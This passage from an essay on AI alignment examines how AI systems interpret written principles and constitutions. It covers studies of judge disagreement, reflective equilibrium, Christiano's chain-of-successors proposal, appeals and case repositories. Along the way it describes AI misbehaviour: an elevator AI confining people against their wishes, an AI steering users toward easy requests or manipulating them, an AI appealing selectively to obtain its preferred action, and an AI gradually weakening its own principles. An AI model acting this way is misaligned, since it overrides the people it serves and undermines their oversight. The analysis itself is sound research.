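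*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. The model learned that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in the elevator to protect them. Later it let them out, because keeping them there longer might do more harm.

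To see how common disagreement is, the researchers asked five models from other developers whether answers in ordinary, real conversations complied with each of 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. But some of the disagreement may come from asking about rules that are irrelevant to the conversation, since it is hard to say whether help with a spreadsheet indicates a desire for humanity's benefit.

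In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for difficult cases by having models write requests in which two values conflict. They drew the values from a list of 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real use. One request was for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its costs. They gave 300,000 of these requests to twelve models and scored each response from 0 to 6 for how far it favored each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most of the twelve diverged in over 70,000.

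Some of this arises because companies train their models on different principles. In a better test of interpretation, three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged the same responses by the same text. They used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave. Across 5,000 responses, pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average.

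Much of this agreement could arise by chance. Each judge objected to about 40% of the responses, so judges who objected at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. The real judges' agreement was only 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which matches the 0.42 that Zhang and colleagues report for a standard measure.

The three judges disagree much as lawyers do, over how to apply a rule. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and one of OpenAI's models wrote it. The OpenAI judge found nothing false in it and passed it, but the Anthropic judge ruled that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be accurate. None of the three was always the strictest, so making one judge more lenient would not be enough to fix the problem.

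In other cases, the principles in the text conflicted. The Model Spec required models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricted dangerous information. If a researcher asked for something risky, a model broke one of these principles whether it helped or refused. All five OpenAI models failed the judges' check in 1.1% of the randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly. When five quite different responses all fail, the most likely explanation is that the text allows no acceptable response.

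### Do rules for reading rules help?

Instructions about interpretation seem to help in practice, even though Kant's regress suggests that they only create more to interpret. He et al. wrote twelve such instructions based on the principles judges use to read statutes. One told the models to read a rule narrowly, by its exact words, and another to read it broadly, by its purpose. When all five models followed the same instruction, they usually agreed more about the five most disputed rules than they did without one. Nearly any instruction helped with some rules, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

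Telling readers to interpret the principles narrowly or broadly can make them agree, but they may still be wrong. The two readings sometimes lead to opposite judgments of the same response, so whoever chooses the instruction also decides those cases. Without an instruction, all five models tended to read broadly. Deliberators who don't want the AI to make this choice for them should say how to read their principles when they write them.

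He and colleagues also had a model rewrite rules to make them clearer. They measured disagreement by having a single model read each rule in all twelve ways. If a share *p* of the readings find that a response complies, the disagreement is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one reading in twelve dissents, it is about 0.41. The table gives the average over 5,000 conversations for three of the five rules they rewrote.

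| Original rule: a response must … | Before | Rewritten rule: a response must … | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and other cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |

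These are large improvements for such small changes, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the meaning of the rule about torture did change. A recipe for soup doesn't discourage torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it clearly complies with the new one. The new rule is probably closer to the original intent, but it also requires less of a model talking to someone who admires torturers. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes judgments more consistent but doesn't ensure that they match the rulemaker's intent. An AI that rewrites its own principles for clarity could gradually weaken them, even if each edit is reasonable.

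*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to keep people involved. Models from different companies apply a text to real conversations. When they disagree, an AI finds the passage that caused the disagreement and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, rejects or sends back. The models must come from different companies because related models share biases and may all misread a passage in the same way. So an AI needs to do more than check that copies of itself agree about what the deliberators meant.

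This brings back a slow version of the loop, as does any review of principles in light of an AI's behavior. But the slow loop is much easier to supervise than a loop inside a forecast, because each correction is on record and someone has approved it.

Later work suggests that the problem persists with better models. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) tested principles that models had inferred from people's recorded preferences. Different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied to a pair of responses, and 72.2% of the time on which response it favored. A single model asked repeatedly agreed with itself only 87.0% of the time on the first question and 80.5% on the second. So using different models accounts for only about eight points of the disagreement over which response a principle favors, and the rest appears even when one model is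 given the same text again.

All of these studies measure how far readers differ from one another, but not how far they differ from the people who wrote the texts, because the researchers didn't ask the writers to decide the disputed cases. Testing this would be useful and practical. The people who write a set of principles could also judge a few hundred cases in private, and researchers could then count how many of those judgments a model predicts from the text alone.

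Even that would be weak evidence about idealized deliberators. People who reflect for thousands of years might write much clearer principles than a company does, or find that their remaining disagreements concern questions with no right answer. An AI able to predict such people would presumably also be a better reader than the models of 2025. But the studies do show that intelligent readers can apply the same short text conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions. They give no reason to expect greater intelligence alone to remove such disagreement, since a more intelligent reader can also find more ways to read a sentence.

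### What published constitutions leave to the AI

Companies that write principles for their models have to decide how much to leave to the model's judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes giving a model clear rules and procedures or cultivating good judgment in it. Anthropic mostly chooses judgment. It compares Claude to an experienced professional who is trusted to use judgment instead of a rigid checklist, and it explains its reasons so that the model can apply them to situations the rules didn't anticipate.

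When it announced the document, Anthropic acknowledged that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test. It therefore keeps a few "hard constraints", which always forbid certain very harmful actions. But it warned that such rules can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly, much like Aristotle's complaint about law.

The document also includes much guidance on how to interpret it. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar notes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that the document defines its terms, ranks its priorities and gives many examples. OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025 relied more on detailed rules and worked examples, and Zhang and colleagues still found conflicts in it. According to one example, models should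 write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing. Zhang and colleagues thought that, by analogy, a model should also write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, but all of OpenAI's models refused. Another reader could say that the essay involves false claims and the tobacco plan doesn't. Examples need interpreting too, because someone has to decide which new cases resemble them.

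*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends adding human decisions about varied cases to a constitution, because it is hard to predict from general words alone what a model will do in a new context. That seems right if the aim is to narrow the model's discretion. People can decide these cases before the model meets a similar one, so the examples don't bring back the loop as a forecast of people's verdict on the model's choice would.

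Anthropic's approach accepts the AI's discretion in most matters and uses hard constraints where a misreading would be worst. Deliberators could do the same. They could forbid a small number of actions in words that leave as few borderline cases as possible, and tell the AI not to consider whether they would have made an exception. The AI would then only have to judge whether an action is of the forbidden kind, without predicting a verdict. The deliberators would have to accept that the AI will sometimes refuse when they would have wanted it to act.

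## Can deliberators set principles and keep a say in particular cases?

Deliberators can prevent some of these mistaken refusals by keeping a say in particular cases, but this usually brings back part of the loop. How much depends on whose judgment the AI seeks, and when.

### Testing principles on invented cases

Deliberators can test their principles before they hand them over. They write a draft, make up cases it would apply to, and decide what should happen in each. When the draft and a judgment conflict, they change whichever they are less sure of. They keep going until the draft and their judgments agree, a state philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. Nelson Goodman described the method for rules of logic, and John Rawls applied it to principles of justice.

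According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls favored a *wide* version, in which people do more than make their initial judgments consistent. They also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology, and they may revise any of their original judgments. Ideally, they would consider every principle they could plausibly accept. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, but deliberators with unlimited time could come much closer than a philosopher can.

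The method can resolve the ambiguity in "Send medicine where it will do the most good." If the deliberators test this principle on an imaginary town whose clinics prepare only when they can count on a delivery, they will notice its two readings. They can then add that the AI should count the good a delivery would do if people could rely on it. With this addition, the AI will divert the real shipment without forecasting a verdict, and the result will be 10 instead of 6.

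Using invented cases avoids the loop because the deliberators decide all the facts, including how any AI in the case behaves, so they never have to predict the real AI. This fails if they start asking what their own AI would really do, or if that AI supplies the cases.

But deliberators can only invent cases they can imagine. Hart gave two reasons why it is hard to regulate the future, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* applies them to AI. People don't know what situations will arise, and they haven't decided what they want in situations they have never considered. Invented cases help with the second problem but not the first. Suppose the deliberators know of ten yes-or-no features that might matter. With enough time, they can judge all 1,024 combinations. If an eleventh feature matters but none of them has thought of it, they will probably give it the same value in every case without noticing.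 The people in 1900 who gave one point for every living person could have tested their function on thousands of imaginary patients without imagining one on a ventilator.

Rawls accepted that the principles someone settles on might depend on the course of their reflection, such as the order in which they consider the cases. Defenders of his method say that people can learn about such effects and correct for them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. An AI could guard against this by predicting several deliberations that consider the same cases in different orders, and relying only on principles that all of them reach.

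People who are attached to a principle may also judge cases to fit it. Some philosophers therefore recommend testing principles against the judgments of the general public, who are less likely to have a theory to defend. Deliberators could similarly have one group judge the cases and another write the principles.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares reflective equilibrium to current training methods for language models, in which people's ratings of answers serve as the judgments and a written constitution supplies the principles. The comparison is incomplete if developers never revise the constitution in light of the ratings. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of bringing judgments into agreement and tests it on language models, linking greater coherence to more accurate and truthful answers. This is encouraging, but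 researchers can measure accuracy only where they know the right answer, and they don't know which moral principles are correct.

### Principles that tell the AI to ask

The deliberators don't have to work out everything themselves. They can use their standing answer to tell the AI to build an assistant that asks living people what they want.

This was Leake's answer to Nardo's doubt that there is a function the AI ought to maximize. Nardo also pointed out that the function would have to be fairly short, perhaps less than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and that the right one might not fit. Leake thought an exabyte was probably enough to describe a communication channel to a person on Earth. If so, it is also enough to describe an assistant that uses the channel to ask people what they want, so the deliberators don't need to write down those people's values.

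Living people can see the real situation and act on it in ways predicted people can't. If the assistant asks the town's council whether to divert the medicine, the council can call the clinics, promise them a delivery and tell them to prepare. Predicted deliberators can only guess what the clinics expect.

As long as the predicted deliberators write their instruction without modeling the AI, the AI can't influence them. It can still influence the living people by ordinary means, because they have seen how it handles requests and may change what they ask for as a result. If its goal is to fulfill as large a share of requests as possible, it has a reason to steer people toward easy ones, as did the AI that scored higher for tidying kitchens than for writing wills.

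Deliberators can reduce this danger by giving the assistant a goal about how it asks instead of how often it succeeds. For instance, they could require it to keep a public record of its questions and to present the options the same way regardless of which answer would be easier for it to carry out. People can write general rules for fair consultation without picturing a particular AI. But the AI still has to interpret those rules, and it could interpret "ask people what they want" in a way that suits it, as it could with any other principle.

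This design also gives up much of what long reflection was supposed to provide. The predicted deliberators may have thought for a million years, but all they decide is to consult living people, who have only an afternoon to think. Leake imagined that the assistant would help people come up with a better scheme, in which case consulting them is mainly a way to gain time.

### Handing the question on, one day at a time

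*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes how people could define a utility function without anyone today judging a distant future. Most of it is about how to make an AI answer honestly when people ask what it knows. If someone solves that problem, a person could ask the AI how each of its possible actions would affect them over the next 24 hours.

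The person uses the answers to compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow. For example, in one version the AI has locked the door, and in another it hasn't and the person has missed a meal. Today's person picks the version they would rather trust to decide what happens next, or picks somebody else or a machine. The AI predicts whom the chosen person would pick in turn, and repeats this for many steps. It then takes the action it expects the last person in the chain to like best.

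The result is a utility function, but it comes from a long series of judgments about particular, familiar situations. Nobody has to evaluate a world much stranger than their own, because the people later in the chain have had time to learn about theirs.

Christiano meant this to avoid two problems with his 2012 proposal: an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract goal, and people in such a strange simulation might reach different conclusions than real people would. In the new version, he wanted everyone in the chain to be indistinguishable from people living ordinary lives, so that none of them would conclude from their surroundings that they existed only to define a utility function.

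The AI couldn't predict in any detail what the last person in the chain would think, but the three authors expect it wouldn't need to. It could guess that future people will be unhappy if they have lost control of the world, so it would keep people safe, gather resources and influence for them, and wait for them to decide how to use these. This assumes that an AI can protect people fairly easily while competing with other AIs for influence, and that people are content for it to do little else in the meantime.

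Small mistakes could add up over such a long chain. If each day's choice has a 0.01% chance of handing the decision to someone with worse judgment, and nobody recovers from such a mistake, the chance of avoiding one is about 69% over ten years and less than 3% over a hundred. The paper's reply is that people already take this risk, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair reply if people in the chain can notice and correct mistakes as well as people do now, but it is less reassuring if the AI makes their world change much faster.

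### Can the AI influence the people in the chain?

The people in the chain know the AI well because they live with it. It could therefore try to make them easy to please instead of serving them well. The 2021 report's main protection against this is to have people judge possible futures other than their own. If the people in a future are delighted only because the AI has manipulated them, someone outside that future can still rate it low.

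Some manipulation would be too subtle for an outsider to notice. The report imagines a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, that leads someone to devote their life to making paperclips five years later, with nothing in between that looks wrong. But the person could have seen many other advertisements that seemed just as harmless, and nearly all the resulting versions of the person would think the paperclips were a waste. If one version in a hundred rates the paperclip future 10 and the others rate it 0, its average rating is 0.1. The AI can therefore reject that future without knowing how the advertisement works.

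Averaging can also reject the right answer. Suppose people slowly lose their minds in any atmosphere slightly different from the one they evolved in. If the AI considers many possible atmospheres, most of the people it predicts will be mad, and they will outvote the sane ones. The proposed remedy is to give more weight to conditions like those people have always lived in. This seems sensible for air, but it is harder to say which conditions are normal for a society that has never had such an AI.

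Wei Dai raised two objections in an exchange with Christiano about the report. The first was that an AI that wants power only needs to predict likely futures, so it may be bad at predicting someone who lives in an unlikely one. The second was that the last person in the chain will be busy with their own life, so it is unclear how the AI would get their opinion about what to do today. The AI could copy them into a simulation and explain the situation, but the copy would then know it was not in the real world, a problem the new proposal was meant to avoid.

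Christiano replied to the first objection that the people in the chain should be very similar to those who will actually exist. He replied to the second that each person would only have to say what they want in their own future, much as they would give instructions to their AI. If the AI couldn't carry out those instructions because it had failed to gather enough resources earlier, it would look for a better action today. The people in the failed future would never know that they had helped to rule it out.

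Christiano conceded that the strong form of this probably can't work. Some people will become wiser and see that something in their past was a mistake. If they say so, the AI may choose a different action and they will never exist, so they have a reason to say that everything is fine. More generally, people may look for signs that a possible future is their own and prefer it for that reason. He thinks other approaches have this problem too, often more severely.

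This concession brings back the original loop. Suppose future A is really worth 6 and future B is worth 9, but people add 5 to whichever future they live in. People in A rate A at 11 and B at 9, so they choose A. People in B rate B at 14 and A at 6, so they choose B. If the AI expects to bring about A and consults the people who would live there, they confirm its plan. If it expects to bring about B, the people in B confirm that plan too. Both answers are self-consistent, although B is better. Asking people to judge other futures as well doesn't help, because they compare those futures with their own, which they overrate.

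### Appeals

The AI could also apply the principles when they are clear and predict the deliberators' verdict when they aren't. If the principles settle 95% of 10,000 decisions, the AI has to predict the verdict in the other 500.

Those 500 cases may include the most important ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that most applications of a rule are clear, while the cases that go to court are often those where the rule's meaning is in doubt. New technologies and conflicts between principles are likely to produce unclear cases, and both can have large consequences. If an unclear case matters 20 times as much as a clear one, the 500 appeals together matter slightly more than all the other cases combined.

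There could also be far more than 500 appeals. In the test of OpenAI's Model Spec described earlier, pairs of AI judges disagreed on 28% of responses. The requests in that test were unusually difficult, but if readers disagreed as often about an AI's ordinary decisions, 2,800 of the 10,000 would go to appeal.

Appeals give the deliberators the details of a real case, along with the forecasts that cause the loop. The principles help, because deliberators can often use them to work out how the AI will act later instead of predicting it separately. But suppose the right verdict depends on 20 of the AI's other decisions, each with a 5% chance of being an appeal too. The chance that none of them is an appeal is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two-thirds of appeals would depend on the outcome of at least one other.

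Who decides when to appeal also matters. An AI that can predict the verdict might appeal only when it expects a favorable one. Suppose its own reading of the principles would permit its preferred action in half of the unclear cases, and the deliberators would independently permit it in half. By choosing between the two answers, the AI could take that action in 75% of those cases. Courts avoid this problem by letting the losing party, not the judge, decide whether to appeal. Designers could send a case to appeal whenever several independent AI readers disagree, or whenever someone affected by the decision objects. The second rule would also catch cases like Fuller's memorial truck, where everyone agrees on what the words mean but the result may be wrong.

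Deliberators could answer an appeal with an amendment that covers all similar cases. If each amendment settles ten appeals, they can settle 500 appeals with 50 amendments instead of 500 verdicts, which gives the AI fewer chances to influence them. But a mistaken amendment affects ten decisions instead of one.

### Keeping decided cases beside the principles

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends the last design, in which people decide many cases in advance and give them to the AI with the principles. The essay describes a test in which developers trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model behaved quite well, but more specific principles gave the developers better control. A model given only a general phrase infers the meaning from its training data. Decided cases show it what the people who wrote the phrase meant.

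Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe how to build such a collection. They tried the method on legal advice, starting with 33 questions, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what its legal strategy should be. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed whether an AI should refuse to answer such questions, answer in general terms, give specific advice or ask for more information. They also said which facts would change their minds, such as whether some players were children. A language model then wrote new versions of each question that varied those facts. In the last step, members of the public rate the possible responses to each version and correct cases that don't make sense.

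The experts' discussion is especially useful because it shows which facts matter. Without it, an AI might not know what to learn from an example. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from this alone whether it matters which hand his father uses, or whether he should put the hat under his seat. But the new versions vary only facts that the experts thought of, so they share the main weakness of other invented cases.

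An AI can learn things from decided cases that written rules leave out. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023; final results published in 2025), Chen and Zhang compared the two. People and language models predicted which comments three Reddit communities would remove and how toxic two groups of people would find various posts. Some used written guidelines, while others looked at similar past cases, marked the ones that applied, and based their answers on those. For four of the five groups, using past cases led to better predictions of the group's own decisions. People's accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points, and the models' by 21 to 33.

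The improvement was significant only when the chosen cases determined the answer, not when people looked at the same cases and then made their own decision. This is good evidence that a community's past decisions contain information about its standards that its published rules don't. It is weaker evidence against principles in general, because deliberators with plenty of time could write much fuller principles than a forum's moderators do.

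A collection that determines the AI's decisions also has to be correct. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it isn't. They chose 65 requests for refunds and similar benefits that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They then gave each request to seven language models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, along with the written policy that applied and three very similar past cases.

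In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek never approved the refund in six attempts when the past cases were marked "deny". It always approved the refund when the researchers changed those decisions to "approve", although the facts of the past cases clearly called for denial. Across all the requests, changing the recorded decisions raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29 points, and warning it that they might be wrong reduced the effect to 22.

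Three of the other six models also followed the recorded decisions. The largest Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not, but the facts of the past cases still influenced them. When the researchers showed only the facts, without the decisions, all six Claude and GPT models had approval rates 13 to 41 points lower after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to an apartment with no water at all. Comparison also influenced people who judged injuries beside financial losses, so an AI that uses decided cases may bring back a problem that principles were supposed to avoid.

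Showing past cases with the correct decisions didn't always help either. When a search program chose the cases from a collection, Opus agreed with human judges 20 points less often, and Sol 15 points less often, than when they were given only the policy. The models weren't necessarily wrong, because the judges had also seen only the policy and most of the requests had no clear answer. Yao and colleagues also wrote the past cases to be near copies of the requests, and real collections will contain fewer of those. Still, the results suggest that adding examples to a good set of principles can change decisions in ways nobody intended, and that designers should test each new model for this.

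If people decide all the cases before the AI acts, they avoid the slow loop that comes with reviewing its behavior. The loop returns if they keep adding verdicts on the AI's own choices. Even when all the cases are decided in advance, the AI may still choose which ones to look up, and could search for those that allow its preferred action. Designers can prevent this with a fixed search rule.

The table compares the five designs.

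| Design | How often does the AI consult the deliberators? | What do they know about the AI? | How much context do they see? | Who interprets the principles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles tested on invented cases | Once, before it acts | Nothing about this AI, because they make up the behavior of any AI in a case | Every detail of the invented cases, but no real ones | The AI |
| Principles that tell the AI to ask | Predicted people once, living people as often as the principles require | Predicted people need to know nothing; living people know how it has treated them | Living people see the real situation, partly through the AI's account of it | The AI decides how to ask; living people decide what they want |
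| Handing the question on | At every step of a long predicted chain | What they have learned from living with it | Their own lives, and the AI's answers about possible futures | Each person in the chain, for the next step |
| Appeals | Once for the principles, then once for each unclear case | Whatever they need in order to judge the case, often including what it will do next | The real case, as the AI describes it | The AI in clear cases, the predicted deliberators in unclear ones |
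| Decided cases beside the principles | Once for each case in the collection, usually before it acts | Nothing, unless the collection includes its own past choices | The cases in the collection, but not the new one | The AI, which also judges how far a past case resembles the new one |
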